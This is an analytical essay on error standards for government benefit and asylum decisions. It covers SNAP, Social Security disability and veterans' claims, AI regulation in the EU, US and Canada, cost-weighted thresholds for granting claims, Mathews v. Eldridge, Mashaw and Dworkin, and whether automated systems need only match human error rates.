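Recent bills are direct evidence that states are planning to demand more proof. Legislators in 35 states introduced about 100 bills in 2026 in response to the law's SNAP changes, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). Bills in nine states would require every citizen who applies to document their citizenship or have it checked in a federal database, and several of these bills passed. A citizen who cannot find her birth certificate is still eligible but may now have more trouble proving it.

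Older research supports both steps of the argument. To control payment errors among people with earnings, states often required them to prove their eligibility again after a short period. *Effects of More Frequent Recertification*, a chapter of a study published by USDA, warns that this may unintentionally reduce participation. In *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville measured the effect of one small obstacle, an interview late in the month, which left less time to reschedule if the household missed it. Households with late interviews were over 20% less likely to stay on SNAP than those with earlier ones. Those that lost benefits because of the later date lost an average of $600 over the following year. Many soon re-enrolled, which suggests that they had been eligible all along.

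The error rate for refusals fell from 44.5% in fiscal year 2023 to 38.3% in 2025, so there is no sign that states became more careless about refusals as the new penalties approached. But more eligible people could still have failed to meet new paperwork demands. To find out, states would have to contact a random sample of people who dropped out and check whether they still qualified.

Supporters of the cost shift also have a reasonable argument. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, object to letting states with high error rates keep sending the bill to federal taxpayers. A state that decides who gets benefits but pays for none of them has little financial reason to prevent overpayments. This justifies making states pay for their errors, but not leaving wrongful refusals out of the calculation. Congress may postpone the payments under a farm bill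 proposed in December 2026 (Marketplace, *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors*, 2026).

### The 90.6% floor for disability decisions

State agencies that decide disability claims for the Social Security Administration (SSA) must reach at least 90.6% "performance accuracy" on first decisions. SSA's *Performance accuracy standard* defines this as the share of cases that reviewers do not have to return for correction or more evidence. A case missing a required medical record counts as an error even if the record would not change the result. The long-term target is 97%, which SSA pairs with a 99% rate of correct decisions.

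This standard is more balanced than the SNAP rate because it covers refusals as well as grants. But it combines them in one figure, so an agency could stay above 90.6% while making most of its mistakes against claimants.

SSA also sets two speed thresholds, one for each disability programme. Under its *Action we will take if a State agency does not meet the standards* (1991), SSA steps in only when an agency misses the accuracy threshold and at least one speed threshold for two quarters in a row. This makes the penalty slow, and an agency that meets both speed thresholds never triggers it, however inaccurate its decisions are.

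If an agency misses both, it gets up to 12 months of support and then a three-month adjustment period. According to SSA's *Substantial Failure*, SSA proposes to find that the agency has "substantially failed" only if it then fails for two more consecutive quarters. With the full year of support, this takes at least 27 months. SSA can eventually take over some or all of the agency's work.

The law also requires SSA to check at least half of disability allowances before they take effect. SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* covers about 354,000 such reviews in fiscal year 2024. SSA estimated that they would turn about 5,700 allowances into denials, but that only about 3,100 of those would remain denials after all appeals. It therefore expected about 45% of the people who lost an award to win it back. Some may have become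 sicker in the meantime, but others were probably entitled from the start, so reviews meant to catch wrongful allowances also seem to have caused wrongful denials.

SSA estimates that the reviews save $919 million in lifetime benefits and other federal costs, or about $12 for every dollar spent. A review that found wrongful refusals would look wasteful by this measure, however many people it helped, because it would increase spending.

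### The 10% federal limit and the veterans' goal

The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 sets a limit for federal programmes. An agency must publish an estimate of a programme's improper payments if they are likely to exceed $100 million a year, or both $10 million and 1.5% of the programme's spending. If the estimated rate is 10% or more, the programme is out of compliance and the agency must send Congress a plan to fix it. Repeated failure leads to closer scrutiny and proposals to change the law, but no automatic fine. SNAP's rate of 10.62% is over the limit. Outright refusals don't count towards the rate, because they are not payments.

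The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has had accuracy goals rather than a legal minimum. Its best-known goal was to decide claims within 125 days and with 98% accuracy by 2015, but missing it carried no set penalty. VA's quality reviewers examine refusals as well as grants, so wrongful refusals count as errors.

| Limit | Number | Outright wrongful refusals | If an agency misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
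| SNAP payment errors | 6% | Left out | State pays 5% to 15% of benefits, with delays for some |
| SNAP refusals and terminations | None | Counted with procedural faults | No penalty |
| Federal improper payments | 10% | Left out | Plan to Congress |
| Social Security disability | 90.6% accuracy | Counted with other errors | Support, then possible takeover, if also too slow |
| Veterans' claims | 98% accuracy (goal for 2015) | Counted with other errors | No set penalty |

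### AI rules without an error rate

The European Union's AI Act classes many benefit and asylum systems as high-risk. These include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, and software that helps officials examine asylum applications. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifetime, and the developer must state that level in the instructions. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance.

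The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or which errors to measure. A developer could promise 95% overall accuracy, which a system that refused every claim would achieve if only 5% of claimants were entitled. A promise to wrongly refuse no more than 2% of entitled people would be more useful. Because developers must declare accuracy, an agency can at least ask for that figure before it buys a system.

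These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems that public authorities were already using may have longer, because the original Act gave them until August 2030.

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, and give people a way to challenge the results. They must stop using systems that do not comply, unless an official grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate. It might not cover a tool that only summarises evidence,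 depending on how an agency interprets "principal basis". It also does not bind the state agencies that run SNAP and unemployment insurance.

Courts could impose a wider duty. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it is probably acting arbitrarily and violating due process under existing American law. If judges agreed, agencies would have to measure their systems' errors but would still not know what error rate is acceptable.

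Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to linking safeguards to the harm an error could do. Federal departments complete a questionnaire that places a system at one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also test for bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. The directive sets no error limit, so it relies heavily on the human to catch mistakes.

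## Weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful grants

An American state that wrongly refuses food assistance pays no federal penalty, while one that overpays may soon owe millions. Judging whether that balance is right requires deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other. Economists do this by assigning a value to the harm from each kind of error. Critics reply that an eligible person has a right to her benefit, which adding up harms can leave out.

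### When to grant a doubtful claim

Suppose a wrongful refusal does harm *R*, a wrongful grant does harm *G*, and an official thinks a claimant has a chance *p* of being eligible. Refusing is a mistake only if the claimant is eligible, so its expected harm is *p* × *R*. Granting is a mistake only if she isn't, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *G*. Granting does less harm when:

(1 − *p*) × *G* < *p* × *R*

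which is the same as:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *R*)

If a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant are equally bad, the official should grant a claim when the chance of eligibility is above 50%. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. For example, if ten claims each have a 30% chance of eligibility and a wrongful grant counts as one unit of harm, granting them all would produce about seven wrongful grants and 7 units of harm, while refusing them all would produce about three wrongful refusals and 9 units.

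An official often can't set the threshold for granting a claim by weighing the two errors. If the law requires a claimant to show that she probably qualifies, the threshold is 50%, however bad the official thinks each error is. But the law leaves other choices open, such as when to look for more evidence and where to set an AI tool's cut-off for recommending refusal. A tool that recommends refusal for every claim with less than an 80% chance of eligibility treats a wrongful grant as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even if nobody chose that ratio. The tool's percentages also have to be accurate. If only 10% of the claimants it scores at 30% are eligible, even a well-chosen cut-off will lead to bad decisions.

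Equally accurate systems can also differ in how much harm their mistakes do. The hypothetical Offices A and B were both 90% accurate, each making 100 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The table adds a more generous Office C and counts each wrongful grant as one unit of harm.

| | Accuracy | Harm if refusals are equally bad | Three times as bad | Ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A: 20 wrongful refusals, 80 wrongful grants | 90% | 100 | 140 | 280 |
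| Office B: 80 wrongful refusals, 20 wrongful grants | 90% | 100 | 260 | 820 |
| Office C: 5 wrongful refusals, 110 wrongful grants | 88.5% | 115 | 125 | 160 |

Office C makes the most mistakes, but it does the least harm if a wrongful refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrongful grant. A rule requiring 90% accuracy would allow Office B and forbid Office C.

### How delay and savings change the harm

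Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a woman £600 a month and later pays her all the arrears. She still has to manage without the money until then. Assume that each month without it does £100 of harm while she can draw on savings, and £900 once they run out and she falls behind on rent or borrows at high interest.

| | Corrected after 2 months | Corrected after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | £1,800 | £10,800 |
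| Savings for 3 months | £200 | £8,400 |
| Savings for 12 months | £200 | £1,200 |

The same mistake can cause between £200 and £10,800 of harm. Even if an agency can't make fewer mistakes, it can reduce the harm by correcting them sooner.

Many mistakes are never corrected, because the claimant gives up. If the award would have lasted three years, a woman with no savings who never gets it loses £600 a month on top of the £900 of hardship, or £54,000 in all. Suppose that half of wrongly refused claimants win after a year and half never do. The average harm is then:

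*R* = (£10,800 + £54,000) / 2 = £32,400

A wrongful grant that nobody discovers for three years costs £21,600, so the threshold is 21,600 / (21,600 + 32,400), or 40%.

The next table compares this with two other claims, one for a small benefit and one for asylum. The benefit is a single payment of £300. Wrongly refusing it causes £30 of harm if the office corrects the mistake within weeks and £300 if it never does. For asylum, the table assumes that sending a refugee back to persecution is 100 times as bad as letting someone stay who doesn't need protection, and that appeals prevent such returns in nine out of ten wrongful refusals.

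| Claim | Harm of a wrongful refusal | Harm of a wrongful grant | Grant if the chance of eligibility is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small benefit, 90% of wrongful refusals corrected within weeks | £57 | £300 | 84% |
| Disability support, half corrected after a year | £32,400 | £21,600 | 40% |
| Asylum, one wrongful refusal in ten leads to persecution | 10 units | 1 unit | 9% |

A refusal that the claimant can quickly reverse is little more than a request for better proof, so the 84% threshold is less harsh than it looks. This is true only if people come back with the proof. If the office corrected just 30% of its wrongful refusals, the average harm would rise to £219 and the threshold would fall to 58%.

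In asylum cases, the threshold depends heavily on the right of appeal. If a government abolished that right and six in ten wrongful refusals then led to persecution, the threshold would fall below 2%. A government that makes its first decisions harder to correct therefore has to make them much more carefully.

No official could sensibly grant every asylum claim with a 2% chance of being sound. Nearly everyone who applied would succeed, more people without a good claim would apply, and voters might stop supporting asylum. The formula leaves out these effects because it treats each claim separately and assumes that *G* stays the same however many wrongful grants there are. A very low threshold is better treated as a reason to investigate thoroughly before refusing anyone.

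People can also reasonably disagree about *G* in the other two cases. Money paid to an ineligible person is a loss to the treasury but a gain to her, and she may be poor too. Someone who counts her gain will set *G* below the sum paid, while someone who worries about public trust in the programme may set it above. *R* is higher if a wrong decision also brings a penalty, as it did for Dutch parents labelled as fraudsters.

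### When more checking is worth its price

Officials can often reduce both kinds of error by investigating further, but that takes time and money. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (2024) points out that spending a country's entire GDP on finding the truth in one dispute would destroy society. He also doubts that courts should aim only for the fewest errors, or for a fixed ratio of true to false positives. He argues in *Accuracy in Adjudication* (Kaplow, 1998) that the benefits of greater accuracy vary greatly by context.

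A hypothetical office can pay staff £50 to reread each of its 1,000 files, as often as it likes. Each round finds fewer mistakes because earlier rounds have caught the easy ones.

| Round of checks | Mistakes corrected | Cost of correcting one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | £1,667 |
| Second | 10 | £5,000 |
| Third | 3 | £16,667 |

All three rounds are worth paying for in disability support, where even a wrongful grant costs £21,600, but not even the first round is worth paying for with the £300 benefit.

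Software changes this calculation because one test can prevent many mistakes. If an agency spends £50,000 testing a rule that would have wrongly refused 1,000 people, it pays £50 for each mistake it prevents. Wrongly refusing the small benefit does £57 of harm, so the test is worthwhile even for that benefit.

Extra checks add to staff costs and make everyone wait. Suppose Office A handles disability support, and an extra check costing £200 a claim would halve both kinds of error. It would prevent 10 wrongful refusals and 40 wrongful grants, which together would have done about £1.19 million of harm. The staff would cost £200,000. If the 400 eligible claimants have no savings, each month of waiting does another £360,000 of harm. If the check takes one month, staff pay and the harm from waiting total £560,000, so it is clearly worth doing. If it takes three months, the total is £1.28 million,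 which is more than the harm it prevents.

The office could avoid this by checking only doubtful claims. If the 200 most doubtful claims included all 50 of those mistakes, and 80 of the 200 came from eligible people, a three-month check would cost about £256,000. The office could also pay people provisionally during the check, but would then have to recover money from those who did not qualify.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and its three factors

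The US Supreme Court weighed similar costs in the case of a man named Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and told him he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but his benefits stopped. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments ended, a right the Court had recognized for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

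The Court ruled against him. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding what procedure the government owes someone before it takes something away:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken deprivation under the existing procedure, and how much other safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require

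These correspond roughly to the harm of a wrongful refusal, the number of mistakes that extra checking would prevent, and the cost of that checking.

On the first factor, Powell reasoned that a claimant who eventually won would get full back pay, so she risked only going without the income while she waited. He also thought a disabled worker was likely to need that income less than a welfare recipient did, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty and the family might have savings or other help. But the wait was more than a year. According to a footnote in the opinion, the median family of a disabled worker in 1965 had an income of $2,836 and held $940 in cash, stocks and bonds, or about four months' income. Mean savings were $4,862, which suggests that a few families held much of the money. On these figures, a typical family would have used up its savings long before the hearing.

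On the second factor, Powell thought a hearing would add little, because these decisions depend mostly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing. On the third, he expected almost everyone to ask for a hearing if benefits continued until it took place, and he doubted that the government could recover much of the money from those who lost. He warned that the cost "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

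### Three reversal rates for one programme

The two sides gave the Court very different figures for how often the agency's decisions were overturned.

| Reversal rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 58.6% | Reversals, out of reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed |
| 12.2% | Reversals at any stage, out of all denials |
| 3.3% | The same, leaving out reversals at reconsideration |

Powell called such figures relevant but "certainly not controlling". He was right to be cautious, because claimants could add new evidence at any time and the agency had arranged a new medical examination in 30% to 40% of appealed cases.

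He was less careful when he called the 12.2% the "overall rate of error", since it leaves out mistakes that nobody challenged. The 3.3% also leaves out people who won at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months. The shorter wait is a good reason to count less harm in those cases, but the agency had still stopped the benefits of people it later decided should have them.

The test still governs American due process law (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, *The New Due Process*, 2026). *Adaptable Due Process* (Parkin, 2012) argues that courts may need to reweigh its factors for welfare recipients, partly because agencies now cut off benefits using automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and partly because free legal help has become scarcer.

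### Mashaw's criticism

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the Court had concentrated on technique when it should have asked which values due process protects. He developed the argument in a 1985 book, which Cass (1986) reviewed in *Due Process in the Administrative State*.

One of Mashaw's complaints is that a court trying to minimise the harm from errors needs an enormous amount of information about how procedures work and what people value. The reversal rates available to the Court in 1976 were disputed, and the savings figures were more than ten years old. A legislature can usually gather such information more easily than a judge, so judges who accept this approach have little ground for overruling the legislature, even when it has treated people badly.

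His deeper complaint is that accuracy matters partly because it shows respect for the person. An agency shows respect by making rational, consistent decisions that she can understand. A correct refusal without usable reasons fails this standard, even though it doesn't add to the error rate.

Cass found this alternative the least successful part of the book. Claims to respect also have to be weighed against other claims, and Mashaw gives no clear way to do so. That criticism seems fair. Mashaw's practical complaint has held up better, though an agency could now address much of it by auditing random samples of its decisions and recording how long people wait for corrections.

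Mashaw suggested something similar in 1974. According to Marcus and colleagues, he wanted due process to cover how agencies design, monitor and improve their systems, as well as each person's hearing. They want courts to adopt this idea because millions of people have a formal right to be heard but can't use it effectively. A regular audit protects those people too, and it could cost far less than a hearing in every case.

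### Dworkin on moral harm

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses a claim from a disabled woman who has plenty of savings, then pays her a year later. If errors are weighed by the harm they cause, this one hardly matters, so the agency should take less care over her claim than over a poorer woman's, even though both have the same legal right to the money.

The cost argument leaves out what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin calls "moral harm". In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), he defines it as the injury of suffering an injustice, which is additional to "bare harm" such as pain, lost money or frustrated plans. Moral harm doesn't depend on how anyone feels. If historians discovered that a man executed decades ago was innocent, they would conclude that what happened was worse than they had thought, although his suffering was the same.

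Dworkin imagines a society that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but designs its trials by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The society treats framing someone as a grave wrong but convicting her by accident as no injustice. Dworkin thinks the deliberate conviction is worse, because it involves a lie and singles her out, but finds it implausible that the accidental one involves no moral harm.

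Once Congress has specified who qualifies for disability benefits, those people have a right to them, and a mistaken refusal is an injustice as well as a loss. Dworkin argues that if the Court in *Mathews* counted only the loss, it made a serious mistake. He doesn't conclude that Eldridge should have won, since the cost of hearings might still have outweighed the loss and the injustice together.

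In the formula, moral harm would be an extra amount, *M*, on the claimant's side:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *R* + *M*)

If a society judged the moral harm of wrongly refusing disability support to be as serious as the other harm, *M* would also be £32,400, and the threshold would fall from 40% to 25%. The woman with savings would also get more protection, because *M* doesn't depend on her bank balance.

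Wrongful grants may involve less moral harm than wrongful refusals. Dworkin notes that civil law generally treats mistakes in either direction as equally unjust. But in most lawsuits, money wrongly awarded to one person comes from another who had a right to keep it, while the cost of a benefit paid in error is usually spread across all taxpayers. When housing is scarce, however, a place given to the wrong household may be taken from one that qualified.

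### Why rights don't require perfect accuracy

On Dworkin's view, the state need not spend whatever it takes to prevent wrongful refusals, even if they are injustices. A society that put avoiding injustice before everything else could never spend money on better roads as long as more spending could make its trials a little more accurate.

The limit comes even sooner in a benefits programme with a fixed budget. If an award costs £21,600 and preventing one more wrongful refusal costs £50,000, the agency must give up more than two awards to save one. But many programmes must pay everyone who qualifies, whatever the total. In those programmes, the extra money for accuracy comes from taxpayers or other services, so Powell's warning about the pockets of the deserving is weaker.

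Dworkin's middle position gives people a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper importance, and a right to consistency, meaning that the state must take injustice as seriously in one person's case as it does elsewhere in its law. Neither right guarantees a particular level of accuracy. An agency that could prevent some wrongful refusals at almost no cost but didn't would violate the first right, even if its error rate were only 1%. An agency with a 5% error rate might respect both rights if every further improvement were extremely expensive.

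A critic can object that nobody knows how large *M* should be. Dworkin accepts that reasonable people will disagree, and uses the right to consistency to settle some practical cases. American law, for example, requires review of many disability awards before they take effect but has no similar rule for refusals. Defenders of this difference would have to explain why the law does more to prevent wrongful spending than injustice to claimants.

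For the rest, Dworkin would often let a majority decide how much to spend on accuracy, provided that everyone runs roughly the same risk of being harmed by mistakes. Disability insurance nearly meets that condition, since almost any worker could become disabled. Asylum doesn't, because the citizens who vote on how carefully to decide claims will almost never have to make one.

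## Whether matching the human error rate is enough

An agency can avoid arguing over how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant by asking something simpler: does the software make more mistakes than its officials do? If it doesn't, the agency can defend using it like this:

1. The public already tolerates the officials' error rate.
2. The system makes mistakes no more often on the same claims.
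3. Nothing else that matters gets worse.
4. The agency may therefore use the system.

The parity argument, that matching the human error rate is enough, is most persuasive when the system is more accurate than the officials. Suppose 10,000 entitled people claim a benefit each year, and officials wrongly refuse 8% of them while the system would wrongly refuse 5%. An agency that keeps its officials because it dislikes machines making decisions will wrongly refuse 300 more people a year, and would struggle to justify that to any of them.

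In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) ask only that a system do better than the status quo. They even think that due process might one day require agencies to use algorithms, if these proved fairer and more consistent than people. They add that fatigue, poor memory and prejudice affect human reasoning, which is also hard to inspect.

Their test requires an improvement, though not necessarily in accuracy. They would consider accepting a few more mistakes in sorting mail if automation made it much cheaper, but not in spotting safety risks on oil rigs. They also require that the agency first have the money and skills to maintain the system, a precisely defined goal, and plenty of data that match the people the system will decide about. Without these, they would leave the work to officials.

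### When the officials set a bad standard

The first premise equates what the public puts up with and what is acceptable. In the year to October 2025, 54% of the asylum decisions the Home Office reviewed were satisfactory by the inspectors' count, against the department's own target of 75%. An AI system that also scored 54% would match human performance but miss that target.

A defender can reply that matching a bad standard does no extra harm, and that beating it helps people now. That is a good reason to prefer the system to the status quo, but the agency usually has other options. Suppose the same money could pay for enough staff to cut wrongful refusals to 4%. The system, at 5%, would do better than today's officials but wrongly refuse 100 more people a year than the larger staff. This possibility is realistic, because reviewers in the Colorado unemployment trial preferred the questions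 written by officials without a backlog to those written by the language model.

Parity with officials also becomes harder to check once software takes over deciding claims, because the agency can't measure how officials would have done unless it keeps giving them a random share of the cases.

### Equal averages that hide unequal errors

Two systems with the same error rate can make their mistakes on different people. In this example, 1,000 of the 10,000 entitled claimants have symptoms that come and go.

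| | Wrongly refused by officials | Wrongly refused by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Steady symptoms (9,000 people) | 720 (8%) | 450 (5%) |
| Fluctuating symptoms (1,000 people) | 80 (8%) | 350 (35%) |
| Everyone | 800 (8%) | 800 (8%) |

The system passes on average, but people with fluctuating symptoms become more than four times as likely to lose a benefit they are due.

Coglianese and Lai point out that a group can do worse than others under an algorithm and still do better than it did before. If the system wrongly refused 2% of the first group and 7% of the second, both would gain. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) adds that human errors can also fall unevenly, and that a system usually cannot equalise every measure of false positives at once. These are good replies to a demand for identical error rates, but they do not justify making one group much worse off than it was under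 officials. The parity test should therefore compare each group's error rate with the officials' rate for that group.

Even that comparison leaves out people with unusual circumstances. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging a rule by how individualised it is, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. An agency could apply this by referring a claim to an official whenever the system's result is uncertain and a refusal would cause serious harm.

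An average error rate can also hide errors that share a single cause, like those of Robodebt. Coglianese and Lai reply that one algorithm may be easier to correct than many officials, but this helps only if someone acts on the fault.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

The third premise is false if software deprives people of something they are owed besides an accurate result. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide badly and machines can do better, as far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing.

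Huq opposes a general right of this kind, though he starts with a case that seems to support it. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and only a conscientious official found the mistake. But a human reviewer who can help someone like Taylor can also be fooled by someone with a bad claim, and Huq expects wealth and education to influence who appeals. He also cites the American federal courts, where judges' sentences diverged more after the Supreme Court stopped treating the sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005.

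Review could increase errors. In the earlier example, Office A wrongly refuses 20 entitled people and correctly refuses 520 others. If all 540 appeal, and reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones, they will correct 16 mistakes and make 26 new ones, raising total errors by 10. But the new errors are wrongful grants, so the appeals still reduce harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

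Huq's evidence also applies poorly to benefits decisions. Much of it concerns officials who overrode predictions about reoffending. A benefits reviewer can learn facts that the first decision lacked, and claimants' spoken evidence was the recorded reason for 37% of PIP reversals in 2023. Huq argues that new facts rarely matter when the law specifies exactly which facts count. But a computer can still have the wrong facts, as in Taylor's case.

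He is more convincing about dignity. Describing your illness or poverty to a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and some people may prefer an impersonal system. His alternative is a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce. At a minimum, the system would need to have sound training data and meet the industry's usual standards.

### Reasons, hearings and someone to answer for mistakes

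A hearing offers little protection if the claimant does not know why she lost. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) warned that automated systems often give poor notice and that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. She proposed replacing part of the contest between claimant and agency with investigations of the system's quality.

Citron also identified a weakness in the cost-benefit test of *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Working out how a system reached its result has a high fixed cost, but it benefits everyone the same fault has harmed. If an investigation costs £200,000 and each wrongful refusal of disability support does £32,400 of harm, as in the earlier example, the investigation is justified only when at least seven cases share the fault. A court that weighs only the case before it could therefore turn down the investigation every time.

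Citron and Huq both want checks on the whole system, but a claimant would not learn from these why she lost or get a chance to respond. Gilman reports that Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to contest AI decisions, partly because it respects human dignity. Gilman thinks they are too optimistic about real hearings, where most claimants have no lawyer, but she still wants both hearings and standards for the system's design. That seems right, because an audit can find a fault affecting many claims that no hearing would expose, and a claimant can use a hearing to correct a factual error that matters only to her case.

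Someone also has to answer for the mistakes. Gilman describes a lawsuit over Michigan's fraud system in which a court refused to let the case proceed as a class action, leaving four plaintiffs. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the state officials because they had not violated any clearly established right, although it agreed the program had many imperfections. The private contractors settled. People harmed by a human official's decision can face the same legal obstacle, but dividing the work between a state and its contractors makes it harder to determine who was responsible.

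The third premise could still be true of some systems. An agency could give clear reasons, provide a real hearing, and name an official who must answer for the software. Many of the systems that failed lacked these safeguards, and a low error rate would not have made up for their absence.

### How a lower error rate can produce more errors

Officials can investigate only so many people. Huq notes that machine decisions make it cheaper for the state to use a power, so it may use that power more often. Before Robodebt, Australian staff reviewed about 20,000 files for each tax year. The scheme started with nearly 290,000 discrepancies per tax year. Suppose that officials had got 10% of their 20,000 reviews wrong and a much better system got only 2% of the 290,000 wrong:

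20,000 × 10% = 2,000 mistakes

290,000 × 2% = 5,800 mistakes

The system would need an error rate below 0.7% to make no more mistakes than the officials did.

Even checks that look harmless can cause large combined delays. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, alleged that 40% of Social Security phone claims were fraudulent. According to Gilman, the Social Security Administration then ran automated fraud checks on 110,000 phone claims and found two that were probably fraudulent. The checks delayed claims by three days, or 330,000 days in total if every claim was delayed that long. The agency later dropped the delay but kept the checks.

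More investigations can also recover more of the money people owe, and cheap decisions can clear a backlog of people waiting for help. The objection is weaker for new claims, whose number depends mostly on how many people apply. It is strongest where the agency itself chooses how many people to pursue, as with fraud checks and old debts. In those programmes, the agency needs to limit the number of people wrongly pursued as well as the error rate.

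### Stricter limits, separate limits and automatic grants

Some of these problems suggest holding machines to a higher standard than people. A developer can test software on thousands of old claims before anyone depends on it, and one correction improves every later decision. But a strict limit can do harm. If the law allowed software to wrongly refuse only 2% of entitled people, it would keep out the system with a 5% rate, and officials would go on deciding claims and wrongly refusing 8%. The case for strictness therefore supports requiring steady improvement more than it supports rejecting a system that already does better than officials in every important respect.

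People may react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's, a tendency Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call "asymmetrical forgiveness" in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*. This is a weak reason for a stricter limit on AI errors, because an entitled claimant loses the same money either way. The reaction could still matter indirectly if distrust discouraged eligible people from applying.

Separate limits for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants would stop an agency from replacing the lenient Office A with the harsh Office B, which has the same overall accuracy. But requiring a system to do at least as well as humans on both errors could rule out a very good trade-off, such as wrongly refusing 50 fewer people while wrongly paying five more. The agency would still need to judge how much worse one error is than the other, which matching the human rates had seemed to make unnecessary.

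Another option is to let software grant claims but leave every refusal to a person, as the US veterans' agency did with death benefits. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claimants are entitled, and the software grants 310 claims, 300 of them correctly. Officials then have 690 claims to decide and about 45% more time for each, but only about 14% of the remaining claimants are entitled, down from 40%. Officials who notice this may start to treat the fact that a claim reached them as evidence against it. They need to decide each claim afresh, without seeing a score that shows why the software did not grant it.

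Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight has become a central part of efforts to regulate government algorithms. Requiring a person to make every refusal will protect claimants only if that person has the time and independence to disagree with the system.

### Gilman's case for putting support first

Gilman would change the purpose of the systems. She argues American welfare agencies presume fraud and look much harder for overpayments than for underpayments. She quotes a former caseworker who says staff can be punished for accidentally paying too much but not for denying people what they are due.

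Gilman's "support-first" approach has eight parts. Agencies would not use the word fraud until a human adjudicator had found intent, and they would make applications simpler and write rules in a form that computers can apply directly. They would test algorithms before launch and publish how often accusations are false, and vendors would pay a penalty for baseless accusations. Laws would set standards for accuracy and other qualities, the people affected would help design the systems, and trained staff would make the final decision on any possible overpayment. Gilman also thinks social services should not use a tool that is too complicated to explain, which could rule out many language models.

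She considers acceptable rates of false accusation and missed fraud to be policy choices that the public should debate, rather than technical settings. She cites public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who observe that credit card companies and grocery stores accept some fraud or theft because preventing all of it would make their services impossible to use.

The obvious objection is the scale of recent fraud. Fraudsters stole an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. Gilman accepts that this fraud was real but attributes most of it to organised groups using stolen identities. Agencies could therefore check identities strictly while treating ordinary claimants' mistakes more leniently, although strict checks will also stop some real claimants who lack the right documents.

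Her proposal would make many errors less harmful, though it does not set an error limit. An agency could reasonably tolerate far more false flags for possible underpayment than for fraud, because a false underpayment flag only wastes an official's time.

### What error rates people say they would accept

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of 3,086 people from a representative panel of German households. Interviewers asked about four kinds of judgement: whether someone is creditworthy, will reoffend, suits a job, or lives healthily enough for an insurance bonus. For credit, they asked everyone about the scores of a large German agency. For the other three, they asked half the respondents about computer programs and half about human experts.

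The questions used groups of 100. For example, respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people the agency mistakenly rates as solvent, and gave the highest number of such mistakes they would accept. They thought that algorithms got about 20% to 30% of cases wrong, but would accept only 5% to 7%.

The respondents gave broadly similar answers about human experts. They did not accept the error rate they believed experts had, which undermines the parity argument's first premise. The similarity also gives little support to a much stricter limit for machines alone.

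Copying the 5% to 7% into a benefits law would be a mistake, because none of the four examples was a public benefit and respondents may not have realised what their answers implied. For example, about 21 in 1,000 people default on credit in a year. At the average error rates that respondents accepted, a credit score would catch 20 of those 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979, so about three-quarters of the people it flagged would not default.

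In a later study, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 987 Americans and 1,462 people in Britain in 2022 about benefits claims. Participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, American participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for a decision one week faster, and British participants would accept 5 points more. When the program matched public servants in speed and error rate, British participants slightly preferred the public servants.

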